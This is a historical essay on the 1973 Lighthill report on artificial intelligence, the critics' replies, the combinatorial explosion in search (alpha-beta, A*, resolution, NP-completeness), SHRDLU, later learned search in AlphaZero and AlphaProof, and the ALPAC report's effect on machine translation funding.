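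One technique could also belong to any of the three categories, depending on why someone wanted it. A program that picks out the objects in a photograph belongs to A if a factory wants it for inspecting parts, and to C if a psychologist wants it as a model of human vision. A researcher may also want to know how any system could pick out objects. Lighthill had no category for that motive, so such work went into B, where he judged it by its usefulness to A and C.

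Lighthill's main argument was that AI is a single field only if B connects A and C. Work in A has more in common with ordinary computing and control engineering than with C, and C is closer to neurobiology and psychology than to A. If B did not supply both with enough of value, he reasoned, there was no reason to fund or organise AI as one subject.

Agar thinks Lighthill must have based this scheme, directly or through someone else, on a diagram by Michie, because the two are so alike. Michie had drawn his in a survey for the SRC about the state of computing in 1964. It was shaped like a dumbbell, with advanced computing and automation at one end, computer-based research on the nervous system at the other, and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. But Michie had put machine intelligence inside the automation end, near the bridge, and had used the bridge to represent communication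 between the two fields. Lighthill put a large part of AI research on the bridge itself and then questioned whether the bridge could support it.

### Disappointments in automation and brain research

Lighthill reported that most people in and around AI admitted they were disappointed with the past twenty-five years. As a mathematician, he singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion, which is the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets larger.

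In category A, he compared AI with what industry had achieved over the same period by conventional means. Smith's Aviation had an automatic landing system that outperformed human pilots, and the regulator had demanded evidence of a failure rate below one in ten million before certifying it. Another British company sold equipment that measured cells and metal grains in microscope images. AI's record in pattern recognition was much weaker. Printed characters had been surprisingly difficult to recognise, handwriting was out of reach, and speech recognition worked only with a very limited vocabulary. He considered the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted", and called machine translation the most notorious disappointment of all.

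McCarthy answered the aircraft example well by pointing out that the landing system relies on radio signals that give the plane's exact position relative to a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. AI would be needed to land on an unprepared dirt strip, possibly with cows or potholes on it, that the machine had to find by sight and tell apart from a road. The landing system's success is therefore little evidence of whether AI research is worthwhile. It does matter to buyers, since an airline that wants safe landings will pay for the radio beacon. Sutherland agreed that work in category A should find the most economical solution, however dull.

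Lighthill also observed that programs in this category did well only when their builders supplied a great deal of detailed knowledge about the problem. His best example was Dendral, a Stanford program that used readings from a mass spectrometer, which weighs the fragments of broken-up molecules, to list a molecule's possible structures in order of plausibility. Lighthill called it an excellent example of successful work and credited its success to extremely careful study of how chemical structures affect the readings.

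Lighthill concluded from such cases that if the knowledge comes from people, then people are supplying the intelligence, and the computer contributes "speed, reliability and biddability". He thought this was a serious setback for the more extreme versions of AI. Sutherland considered the point irrelevant, because finding out how to express knowledge so that a machine can use it is a research problem no matter who supplies the knowledge. McCarthy added that much of the field's research, and many of its internal arguments, were about the difficulty of representing knowledge. He said most researchers expected to need progress on this before machines could acquire knowledge for themselves.

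Both replies are right about the scientific value of such work, but they do not answer Lighthill's complaint about generality. Researchers had justified category A partly by promising techniques that would work across many problems, and by 1972 the successful programs were narrow. For example, the knowledge of mass spectra built into Dendral was no help with speech or handwriting.

Lighthill was gentler and vaguer about category C. He wrote that computer models had not produced a breakthrough but had helped psychologists separate theories that might be true from theories that could not be made to work. He thought the best research came from experimenters who knew their data and had learned to program. He scorned plans for machines that would teach pupils by conversing with them, and said the 1970s were the wrong decade to start on them.

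The only specific achievement Lighthill gave for C was the concept of a visual buffer store, a brief memory that holds what the eye has just seen. According to Sutherland, psychologists had borrowed the concept from computer science and then confirmed it by experiments that involved no programming. Sutherland was an experimental psychologist, so his account carries some weight, and it leaves very little evidence for Lighthill's favourable verdict on C. Sutherland still wanted C to have support, but he objected that Lighthill had credited it with ideas that came from B.

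Longuet-Higgins, who had moved to Edinburgh in 1967 to work alongside Michie, agreed with Lighthill about nearly everything but thought he put too much emphasis on the nervous system. Understanding a computer requires knowing about its programs and programming languages as well as its circuits, and Longuet-Higgins thought the same was true of people. He expected the most valuable work in AI to be programs that expressed theories of human abilities such as language and vision, because running such a program exposes defects in the theory. This was the most constructive idea in the symposium, and it gave people who thought like Lighthill a reason to fund some of what he had dismissed. Bushell credits Longuet-Higgins with coining the term "cognitive science" in this reply.

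### Robots, chess and category B

Lighthill found the discouragement in category B more widespread and profound. Machines with cameras and mechanical hands needed huge amounts of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes, even against a fairly clear background. He called the engineering required for the kind of coordination an octopus can learn "repellingly formidable". Programs that solved problems in simple play worlds could be ingenious, but they too worked only when people had built in knowledge of that world. General problem-solving programs had always disappointed on real problems.

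Lighthill admired a language program by Terry Winograd of MIT, but he treated it as an exception that did not change his overall assessment. Sutherland replied that the program was less exceptional than Lighthill claimed, because it drew on ten years of earlier work in category B.

Lighthill also speculated that men build robots to make up for being unable to give birth. His evidence was that robots play games, do puzzles and stack bricks, like children. He called the idea "highly uncertain", but tentatively concluded that builders have a sort of maternal relationship with their robots. Sutherland answered that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the science.

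Sutherland gave a reason for building physical robots that he said was missing from the report. A researcher who describes a scene to a computer has already done much of the work of seeing it. People realised how messy real images are, with shadows, uneven light, missing edges and lines that are not edges, only when machines had to take their input straight from a camera. This argument is strong, and it is also a reply to the first-step fallacy, because it is harder to keep the difficult parts of a problem away from a robot in a real room than from a program with a tidy list of facts.

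Lighthill described the results of chess programs accurately but was weaker on how they worked. The best programs played like an experienced English club player, and masters beat them easily. He thought their skill lay in the evaluation function, a formula that scores a position by adding up features that people have chosen and weighted. McCarthy said that early programmers had believed this too, until experiments proved them wrong. Programs usually lost because they had failed to examine the right line of play, and less often because they scored the final position badly. McCarthy had bet £250 that programs would play better than amateur standard by 1978. But he expected master-level play to need more than improved search, and Deep Blue later won mainly by searching.

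Lighthill compared these results with what people had promised. He admitted that it might be fairer to judge the field by its achievements, but said that able and respected scientists were still making wild predictions in letters to him. They wrote that an all-purpose intelligence with a human-scale store of knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Sutherland thought such forecasts were irrelevant to the merit of the work. He wrote that it would be remarkable if a handful of scientists had matched a million years of evolution in twenty-five years. This is a fair assessment of the science, but a funding council also has to judge what applicants say they will deliver, and their earlier forecasts were relevant evidence for that.

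### Does AI have a subject of its own?

Sutherland, Michie and McCarthy all attacked Lighthill's assumption that B matters only for what it gives to A and C. Sutherland proposed that B should stand for "Basic research", with the aim of discovering what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they were cheap enough for industry or used by any animal. McCarthy defined the subject in almost the same way, as the study of information and problem solving "independently of applications" and regardless of how humans or animals do it. He argued that looking ahead is necessary in chess whether the player is made of neurons or transistors.

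Michie called the subject "intelligence theory" and chose an analogy that would be familiar to Lighthill, a fluid dynamicist. Describing the building of wind tunnels as the bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight would confuse test equipment with aerodynamics, the science that really connects the two. Michie said that robots are likewise test equipment for theories about intelligence.

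Michie's analogy with aerodynamics exposes a fault in Lighthill's scheme. By naming category B after a machine, Lighthill had left no place for the theory that the machine was meant to test, and Sutherland was right that he gave no reason to think such a theory worthless. But by 1973 engineers had relied on aerodynamics for decades, while Michie conceded that AI's equivalent was "at a primitive stage". His analogy describes well what researchers in category B hoped to find, but it doesn't show that they had found much of it.

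Needham agreed with Lighthill's conclusions, but he said that the case for B depended on whether there were general principles that applied across many uses of heuristics. His example of a heuristic was that to get from Cambridge to Edinburgh, one should go first to London. He doubted that there were many such principles, and named one, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael.

The theorem concerns programs that look for the shortest route through a network, which could be a road map or the possible positions of a puzzle. Lighthill had objected that these programs rely on a human estimate of how close each point is to the goal. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that some estimates can be trusted even when they are inaccurate. At every step the program extends the partial route with the lowest total

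f = g + h

where g is the distance travelled so far and h is the estimate of the distance still to go. Suppose that h is never too high. The straight-line distance between two towns is an estimate of this kind, because no road between them can be shorter. Now suppose the program selects a route that has reached the goal and is 100 miles long. It always selects the lowest total, so every unfinished route must have a total of at least 100. Because h is never too high, completing any of those routes would really take at least 100 miles. The program has therefore found a shortest route.

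This holds for any network and any subject, so it is a general principle of the sort Sutherland and Michie had in mind. But the programmer still has to find the estimates, and the proof does not guarantee that the search will finish in a reasonable time. Michie listed further theorems and methods for search, recognition and learning. Together they show that B had some theory of its own, though not yet one that tied automation to the study of the brain.

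The other defence of B was that it had produced useful by-products. Lighthill had already conceded much of this by praising the programming languages that AI researchers had invented, particularly those for list processing, which spare the programmer from deciding in advance how much memory each piece of data will need. He also liked automatic backtracking, in which a program that reaches a dead end returns to an earlier point and tries something else. Michie added that part of the widely used language ALGOL 60 came from McCarthy's AI work.

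Needham said that backtracking was very old, and that people with no enthusiasm for AI had done as much to make complicated programs manageable. Sutherland presented a second idea as a recent insight, that a machine cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before starting on its meaning. Needham replied that he had first met this idea sixteen years earlier, when it was not new. He gave AI researchers credit for packaging such techniques attractively. McCarthy came close to agreeing. He thought AI's practical contributions had been significant but mostly peripheral to its central problems, and that others might have developed many of them without AI in mind.

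So the by-products are a poor reason to fund category B for its own sake, but they are a better reply to Lighthill than Needham acknowledged, because Lighthill judged B by its usefulness to A and C. Lighthill himself said that the languages had proved invaluable in a wide range of programming, and he credited them partly to work in B.

The replies succeed on the central point. Lighthill's conclusion that AI lacked a subject followed from his defining the categories in a way that left the subject out. His factual claims, that category B had not yet unified the field and that general-purpose programs were a long way off, held up better, and his critics said little to refute them.

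These arguments did not settle what Britain should fund. Sutherland defended basic AI research but said that Britain had little first-class work in it. He judged much of the British work to be about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and thought that spending a large sum such as £1,000,000 straight away would not be worthwhile. He recommended sending young researchers to the United States, attracting some Americans to Britain, and providing a PDP-10. Michie wanted the same computer but rejected the criticism, and referred readers to Nilsson's favourable assessment of his unit. A council member could have accepted everything Sutherland said about category B and still voted against a large grant to Edinburgh.

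Michie and Sutherland also disagreed about who should fund the work. Sutherland suggested one panel for all three categories. Michie preferred to leave work close to automation with the council's Engineering Board and give work close to psychology to its Science Board. He wanted to protect research that crossed no boundaries, but his proposal was close to the separation that Lighthill favoured. Michie later called the outcome a "shotgun divorce" between the two wings of AI in *Lighthill 17 years on*.

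Needham's advice to the council was the most cautious. He called AI "a rather pernicious label" for a mixed bunch of activities. He wrote that giving it privileged access to money would be disastrous, but that it would be just as disastrous to decide that AI was bad and should get no money, because that would penalise sound attempts to make computers do new and complicated things.

### The television debate

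The argument moved to television in June 1973, according to the University of Edinburgh's page for the recording, AIAI's *BBC TV* (2017). The programme was part of *Controversy*, a series that the BBC and the Royal Institution staged between 1971 and 1975. In each programme, a speaker defended a contentious thesis in the Royal Institution's lecture theatre before a panel of opponents and an audience who could join in (Cole, 2017). Lighthill faced McCarthy and two opponents who had worked in the Edinburgh department, Michie and Richard Gregory. The chemist Sir George Porter chaired the debate.

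The BBC's listing is titled *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. This was a bigger claim than the one in his report, because a mirage can never be reached. In the report, Lighthill wrote that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever" and declined to speculate about anything after the year 2000. The listing also describes him as very pessimistic about giving robots anything like human intelligence, even with the largest computers.

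McCarthy prepared for the debate with a mid-June note, *General Line Concerning Lighthill Report* (1973), which began with the charge that Lighthill had not understood what AI's basic scientific problems were. A week later, in *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), he planned to refute Lighthill by showing that intellectual mechanisms raise real questions and that experiments can answer some of them. His examples included searching through possible moves, representing what someone else knows, and learning from a teacher.

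In the outline, McCarthy quoted a Soviet colleague's remark that chess is the fruit fly of AI, and asked, "Would Lighthill advocate doing genetics on elephants?" His point was that scientists deliberately study small, convenient cases. That is fair, but geneticists had independent evidence that fruit flies and elephants inherit traits in much the same way, while nobody had comparable evidence that chess resembles the rest of thinking. McCarthy also suggested that psychoanalysing the decision to have a hydrodynamicist analyse AI might be more fruitful than psychoanalysing the people who work in the field.

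He also planned to say that making machines as intelligent as humans might take a long time, and to ask why anyone would declare failure after twenty-five years. This is a sound reply to the claim that general-purpose robots are a mirage, but it helps less with the SRC's question of whether to spend scarce money on the attempt in the 1970s.

McCarthy (1974) wrote to the producer, Dominic Flessati, after seeing the tape. He thought the editing was fair, the programme represented what people had said, and the cuts had mostly improved it. His one complaint was about an exchange in which Lighthill had remarked that hydrodynamics, his own subject, was also to some extent played out, and McCarthy had answered with a dig about not identifying one's field with one's own career. The BBC cut Lighthill's remark but kept the dig. McCarthy regretted this because viewers who knew some physics could have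 used Lighthill's pessimism about hydrodynamics to calibrate his pessimism about AI.

### McCarthy's own complaints about the field

McCarthy ended his review with a list of AI's faults, under the heading "Did We Deserve It?". He said that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed", but that this did not show all was well.

McCarthy's best-known complaint is that much of the field had the "look ma, no hands" disease. Researchers would get a computer to do something no computer had done before and publish a paper saying so, without trying to identify the mechanism responsible and often without a coherent account of how the program worked. His example was a newsletter for AI researchers that printed the moves from a computer chess tournament as if the programs were human players whose inner workings nobody could inspect. He wanted to know why a program had missed the right move, what class of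 positions it had failed on, and how a later program might recognise that class.

McCarthy criticized other habits too. Some mathematicians worked only on theories they could already express mathematically, even when those theories had little to do with intelligence. Every so often someone invented a general scheme that was supposed to handle any problem once it had the right facts. In at least two cases, including Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, faith in the scheme had led to published predictions about what computers would do and by when. McCarthy said the predictions might have come true if the schemes had been as good as their inventors believed. He asked the inventors of future schemes to state their hopes more cautiously.

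Overall he judged AI "only moderately successful", with solid progress perhaps faster than in most social sciences and slower than in many physical sciences. He had gone further in the debate outline, where he listed the lack of theory as a legitimate public complaint about how AI researchers had spent the public's money. He wrote that most experimenters had contributed little to a theory because they did not try.

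This criticism is more useful than most of Lighthill's because it concerns something researchers could have changed. Readers also cannot tell whether a method will scale from a paper that reports only a success.

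## The combinatorial explosion and why small successes did not scale

Most symbolic AI programs solved problems by search. At each step a program had several choices, each choice led to more choices, and together the possibilities formed a branching structure known as a search tree. If there are b choices at every step and the solution is d steps away, the number of paths is about

b^d

Lighthill blamed AI's disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of paths a program must search as problems get longer. This growth is hard to foresee from a successful demonstration. Suppose a program has ten choices at each step and solves four-step problems in one second by trying all 10,000 paths. An eight-step problem would take it nearly three hours, a twelve-step problem about three years, and a sixteen-step problem more than 30,000 years. Every four extra steps multiply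 the work by 10,000, whereas early forecasters had assumed they would add a roughly constant amount.

### Chess and faster computers

Marsland's *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (1986) gives the average number of moves available in a chess position as about 35. Looking six half-moves ahead, or three turns for each player, means considering 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, lines of play. A machine that examines a million lines a second takes about half an hour to do this. A machine a thousand times faster can look only about two half-moves further in the same time, because two more half-moves multiply the work by 1,225. Games often last 80 half-moves or more, so no realistic improvement in hardware would let a program search to the end.

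Programs can skip much of this work. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees it a score of at least 5. It then looks at another move and finds a reply that brings the score down to 3. The opponent may have an even stronger reply, but that doesn't matter, because this move is already worse than the first one. The program can ignore the other 34 replies and everything that follows from them. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, gives exactly the same answer as a full search to the same depth.

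The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it tries the best move first in every position, the number of final positions it has to score falls from b^d to roughly 2 × b^(d/2).

| Half-moves ahead | Full search | Alpha-beta at its best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 105 million |

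No program knows the best move in advance, but trying captures first takes little computation and brings the search closer to the ideal order, since a capture often refutes a bad move. In the best case, alpha-beta nearly doubles the depth a program can reach, so a computer a thousand times faster adds about four half-moves instead of two. The number of positions to search still grows exponentially with depth. McCarthy, whose group at MIT was among the first to use alpha-beta, later observed that people prune this way when they play, but that the first chess programmers, including Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, had not noticed it. ChessProgramming.org quotes the remark on its page *Alpha Beta*.

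A program that searches to a fixed depth can also treat a delayed loss as an avoided one. Marsland describes a position in which Black is bound to lose the queen but can delay the capture by putting pawns in the way. Even a search of eight half-moves might miss the loss, and the program would sacrifice four pawns without saving the queen. A deeper search would catch this loss but miss others that can be delayed for longer.

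### Heuristics and A*

Alpha-beta discards only moves that cannot affect the result, while a heuristic may also discard or postpone moves that probably won't. Chess programmers used such heuristics to keep only the few most promising moves in each position. Marsland considered this dangerous because the program sometimes discarded the move it needed.

The method Needham cited in his comments on Lighthill's survey, which is guaranteed to find the shortest route, is called A*. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) also proved that A* is efficient. If the estimates are consistent with each other, then, apart from some ties, no method with the same guarantee and no better information can examine fewer points on the map.

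The last condition matters because, with an estimate of zero everywhere, A* has no information about where the goal lies and searches outwards in all directions. With straight-line distances, it typically examines far fewer towns. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael added that someone willing to accept a slightly longer route could use higher estimates, give up the guarantee, and often finish sooner.

But even the minimum number of points that a method must examine can be enormous. Helmert and Röger (2007), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, calculated this minimum for A* when its estimates are wrong by only a single step. In one of their problems, the task is to find the shortest way to move the top block of a tower to the bottom. A* has to examine at least 254 arrangements with 8 blocks, and at least 2,605,384 with 14.

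This is because the blocks taken off the tower can be grouped into temporary piles in many ways, all of which lead to equally short solutions. The program has to check them all to be certain that nothing shorter exists. A person would put the blocks on the table and rebuild the tower without proving that this was the shortest solution, and programs that accept any workable plan can also skip that proof. Helmert and Röger report that in another domain, where a robot carries balls between two rooms, such a program solved all 20 standard problems in a few milliseconds, while two of the best programs for finding the shortest plan could solve no more than 8. The explosion therefore comes partly from the problem itself and partly from requiring the shortest plan.

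### Resolution theorem proving

Researchers' hopes for a general method had been highest in theorem proving. In 1965 J. A. Robinson published resolution, a single rule of inference that a machine could apply to any subject written in logic. The rule combines two statements when one contains a claim and the other contains its negation. For example, "it is raining or the road is dry" and "it is not raining or the match is off" together imply "the road is dry or the match is off", because it must be either raining or not. To prove a theorem, a program adds the theorem's negation to the axioms and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction.

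If the theorem follows from the axioms, resolution can always reach a contradiction eventually. This appealed to researchers because they could write down facts about the world as axioms and leave the rest to the machine. But each new statement becomes available for further combinations. Twenty statements form 190 pairs. If every pair produced a new statement, there would be 210 statements and 21,945 pairs, and one more round would bring the number of pairs to about 245 million. Most pairs do not combine, so real programs did better, but they still filled up with true but useless conclusions. And if the supposed theorem does not follow from the axioms, the process may never stop.

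Lighthill reported that the people most involved in this work now stressed how quickly the combinatorial explosion cancelled out any gain from faster computers. McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning, though he admitted that some had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. He was right that the problem was already known, since the Logic Theorist had needed heuristics in 1956 because of it. But his reply did not answer Lighthill's point that nobody had found a general solution.

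### What NP-completeness proves

Meanwhile, mathematicians were finding that many of these difficulties were related. In 1971 Stephen Cook of the University of Toronto published a paper on the complexity of theorem proving. It concerned satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A proposed answer is quick to check, but a formula with 50 variables has 2^50 possible answers, about a quadrillion, which is far too many to try one at a time.

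Cook proved that every problem whose solutions are quick to check can be translated into satisfiability. "Quick" here means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A fast method for satisfiability would therefore solve all of these problems fast. In 1972 Richard Karp of Berkeley showed that 21 well-known problems, including versions of packing, scheduling and route finding, have the same property. Computer scientists call such problems NP-complete. Several closely resembled the practical tasks on Lighthill's list for advanced automation.

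These results gave researchers good reason to stop looking for a fast method that would always work, but they did not prove that none exists. Such a proof would require showing that some problems are quick to check but not quick to solve (P ≠ NP), and Cook and Karp left that question open.

Even if P ≠ NP, NP-completeness is a poor guide to how hard a particular case will be. It concerns methods that must solve every case of a problem exactly, including the hardest, and many cases that people care about are much easier. Programs now regularly solve satisfiability problems from industry with millions of variables by exploiting their structure. A delivery company can also do very well with a route a few per cent longer than the best one.

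NP-completeness results also do not put machines at a disadvantage compared with people. Nobody has shown that people can solve NP-complete problems quickly and exactly either, and if people manage without doing so, a machine might too. NP-completeness is therefore a strong argument against an exact, all-purpose problem solver, but a very weak one against artificial intelligence.

### SHRDLU and the world of blocks

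The best case against Lighthill's pessimism was SHRDLU, a language program by Terry Winograd that Lighthill admired. In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, Winograd (1973) explained that people use all sorts of knowledge to understand a sentence, and nobody could give a program all of it. So he picked "a tiny bit of the world" and gave the program thorough knowledge of that. It was an on-screen simulation of a table with some coloured blocks and pyramids, a box, and a robot arm.

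Within this world, SHRDLU was impressive. When told to pick up a big red block, it first found a space for the green block on top of it. When told to grasp "the pyramid" when there were three, it replied that it did not know which one the user meant, but a few sentences later it took the same phrase to refer to a pyramid it had just mentioned. It could build a "steeple" after the user defined one as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid. If the user kept asking why it had done something, it worked back through its reasons until it answered that the user had asked it to.

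Much of this worked because Winograd stored knowledge as procedures, small programs for carrying out tasks, rather than as facts for a theorem prover to combine. The procedure for clearing the top of a block, for instance, checks whether anything is on it, moves that object if so, and checks again. A goal such as grasping a block calls other procedures, which call others in turn. The program therefore seldom had to search blindly for a plan. It could also answer "why" by going one step up the chain of goals and "how" by going one step down. Winograd rejected resolution theorem proving because he thought it could require astronomical amounts of processing in complex situations.

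The other advantage was that SHRDLU could use grammar, meaning and the state of the table together to interpret a sentence. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings. Either the pyramid is already on the block and should go in the box, or the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on the block. SHRDLU checked the scene, found that only one reading made sense, and carried it out.

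Lighthill doubted that Winograd's program would extend to a wider subject. He noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about a table top. Winograd gave the response time as 10 to 15 seconds a sentence. Lighthill also pointed out that the program could settle ambiguities by logic only because there was so little to talk about. A larger world would require more knowledge, and the program would have to find the relevant parts of it at every step of interpreting a sentence.

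To find "a red cube which supports a pyramid", an example from Winograd's paper, the program tries an object as the cube, then tries objects as the pyramid, and backs up whenever a test fails. There are at most 100 pairs to try with 10 objects, but 100 million with 10,000 objects, and a trillion combinations if the description links three objects. Good indexing would remove most of these combinations, but someone would have to design the indexes, write the procedures, and foresee how they would affect one another.

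Winograd knew that a narrow subject could make a program look more capable than it was. He criticized the algebra program STUDENT for getting impressive results by severely restricting what it had to understand. He argued that his own restriction was different because it let him study general features of language, such as pronouns and references to earlier events. This was a reasonable distinction, and SHRDLU did handle a wide range of English constructions, but that did not show whether the method would work in a larger world. The contents page of MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* lists projects on more powerful problem solving with SHRDLU and on understanding stories. Nobody turned SHRDLU into a program that could discuss ordinary life, and Winograd later became a critic of the whole approach.

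The forum essay *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* argues that the optimism SHRDLU caused was completely wrong but not naive, given what people could see the program do. This seems fair to people who only read the dialogue, but anyone who knew how the program worked had better grounds for doubt, which Lighthill used.

### Whether heuristics count as intelligence

Lighthill's claim that people supply the intelligence in such programs rested partly on his definition of a heuristic program as one that stores a large amount of knowledge from human experience. He therefore counted every success of heuristics as a success of human intelligence.

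McCarthy objected that this was not what "heuristic" meant. A heuristic is any device for reducing search, wherever it comes from. Lighthill's example of route finding supports McCarthy. A* can calculate the straight-line distance between two towns from their coordinates, so nobody has to judge each town. A person chose the formula, but that is true of every computer program, including those Lighthill regarded as conventional engineering.

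Lighthill had a stronger case in chess, where people wrote the programs' formula for scoring positions. Sutherland agreed that a program should eventually develop its own heuristics for a new subject. He conceded that no solution was in sight, but did not accept that the problem was impossible. He thought Lighthill's belief that heuristics could never cope with a large store of knowledge was "almost an act of faith", because nobody could yet know how much they would be able to handle.

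Sutherland had some evidence for his view. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM had described a draughts program that adjusted the weights in its scoring formula by playing against itself. Samuel supplied the list of features, so the program learned only part of its heuristic, but it learned that part without a human expert. Lighthill wrote that learning was not considered applicable to computer chess "at present", and that most people who had studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect general learning systems with large stores of knowledge before the end of the century. He was right about that timescale. The argument about where heuristics came from depended on whether machines could learn them, and in 1972 they could barely do so.

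### How learning got round blind search

A program can shrink a search of size b^d by considering fewer choices at each step, which reduces b, or by judging a position without playing it out, which reduces d. People had always done both by hand, but programs later learned to do them from examples or practice.

Go was the clearest test. A player often has more than 200 possible moves, so six moves, three by each player, can produce over 60 trillion sequences. McCarthy wrote that the ideas that worked for chess were inadequate for go. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. A year later its successor AlphaZero learned go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, by playing against itself. For each position, its neural network estimated who would win and gave every move a probability, and the program spent most of its search on the likely moves.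 It beat Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. Stockfish's developers have since added a small neural network to score positions while keeping its alpha-beta search, and the combination works well.

AlphaZero directly answers Lighthill's complaint, because no human expert supplied its judgement of positions. But go still has as many possible lines of play as before, and the program cannot guarantee that it has found the best move. It accepts a very good guess instead of certainty, which is the trade-off that Hart, Nilsson and Raphael had described for route finding.

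Language models avoid a different explosion. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10^94 possible sequences of 20 words, so a program could never list them all and pick out the sensible ones. A model instead calculates which words are likely to come next, selects one, and repeats. Training builds a great deal of knowledge into the network, and the model does not search the training text each time it answers. More text has mostly made trained networks better, whereas Lighthill, who defined the explosion in terms of a growing store of knowledge, expected more knowledge to make a general system harder to run.

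In mathematics, learned guidance has revived the kind of proof search that resolution could not scale. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which its developers described in *Nature* in November 2025, writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A neural network suggests which steps to try, and the system trained by attempting millions of problems. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false theorem, because the checker rejects any step that does not follow. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, though it took up to three days. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems within the time allowed to human contestants, writing their proofs in ordinary language. AI systems have since proved theorems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to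 prove.

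## The funding cuts of 1966 to 1980 and whether they made a winter

In popular histories, the first AI winter consists of four events: a hostile American report on machine translation in 1966, new limits on military research around 1970, the end of a DARPA speech programme in 1976, and the British cuts that followed the Lighthill report. Different people made these decisions for different reasons, and some of them were not judging AI at all. American machine translation lost most of its funding because it had disappointed its sponsors, but the evidence that the same happened to AI as a whole is much weaker.

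### The ALPAC report on machine translation

The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) began work in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two members had once done machine translation research and had become disillusioned with it, according to *ALPAC*, a thirty-year retrospective on the report (Hutchins, 1996). The committee reasoned that the government could fund such research either as science or as a way to get better or cheaper translations. It judged that most of the money had been spent to improve translation or lower its cost, so it first asked whether the government had a translation problem.

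In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC found no shortage of translators. About 500 were registered with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation bureau, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation of every kind. ALPAC was puzzled that anyone would spend heavily on mechanising "a small and already economically depressed industry".

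The ALPAC report's cost comparison relied mostly on the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, which ran a machine translation system for Russian documents and paid people to correct the output.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Air Force machine translation, corrected by an editor | $36 (Russian words) |
| The Air Force division's own translators | $40 (Russian words) |
| Outside translators on Air Force contracts | $33 (Russian words) |
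| JPRS | $16 (English words) |

ALPAC found machine translation twice as expensive as human translation only in its comparison with JPRS, though the usual summary, given in Hutchins (2014), omits this qualification. Corrected machine output cost slightly less than the division's own translators and slightly more than its contractors. Even the JPRS comparison is rough. An English translation usually has more words than the Russian original, which makes the JPRS price look lower than it was, but the Air Force's machine figure left out overhead and the cost of the equipment.

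Correcting the output and putting together the final pages accounted for over 70% of the cost, so a faster computer would not have helped much. These steps also slowed the service. An average document took 109 days, while JPRS guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

The evidence on quality was stronger. In one study, people read physics documents in different translations and answered questions about them. They read uncorrected machine translations 21% more slowly than human ones, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Correction reduced these gaps to 11% and 13%. For earth science documents, comprehension was still 23% lower after correction.

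ALPAC also asked seven editors to rank ten translations, five from JPRS and five from the Air Force. JPRS did better, but one of the committee's members ran a statistical test and found that the difference could easily have been chance. One of the Air Force's five was a rough draft by a human translator, and it came last.

The most damaging comparison was with a demonstration that IBM and Georgetown University gave in January 1954. ALPAC pointed out that the samples from 1954 were easier to read than the newer ones. The 1954 output included sentences such as "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine." Ten years later, a descendant of the Georgetown system translated an article on space biology and rendered guinea pigs as "maritime piglets".

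Hutchins considers this comparison a major flaw in ALPAC's method, since the 1954 program handled only a restricted set of sentences and the later ones had to handle unprepared text. He is right that the comparison does not measure progress, but it does show how badly the 1954 demonstration had misled people about machine translation of ordinary documents, which was ALPAC's main point. Pierce later wrote that "miniature models of language have proved seriously deceptive in the past". Bar-Hillel had made much the same complaint several years before.

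Pierce concluded from this that researchers should work on a larger scale. He asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year to fund computational linguistics (the study of language with computers) at four or five centres. Machine translation and related work had received about $2 million a year over the previous decade, so total funding for language research would have risen if the agencies had followed his advice. He made the request because people feared that the report, read by itself, would end support for computational linguistics too.

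### What happened to the translation money

ALPAC counted $19.8 million of government support up to 1965: $11.9 million from the Department of Defense, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and $1.3 million directly from the CIA. Hutchins thinks American research on machine translation received only $12 to $13 million. ALPAC's total includes a linguistics project in Pennsylvania that even contemporaries did not consider to be machine translation, a good deal of computer equipment, and $59,000 for ALPAC itself.

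Some of the fall in funding came before the report. The Air Force supplied nearly half of the total, and its spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962. It rose to $2 million in 1964, the year the division's translation system became fully operational, then fell to $680,000 in 1965. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that sponsors had been losing faith and reducing funds for four or five years. The NSF was slower to withdraw, and in 1965 it still granted more than $200,000 each to Wayne State University and the University of Chicago.

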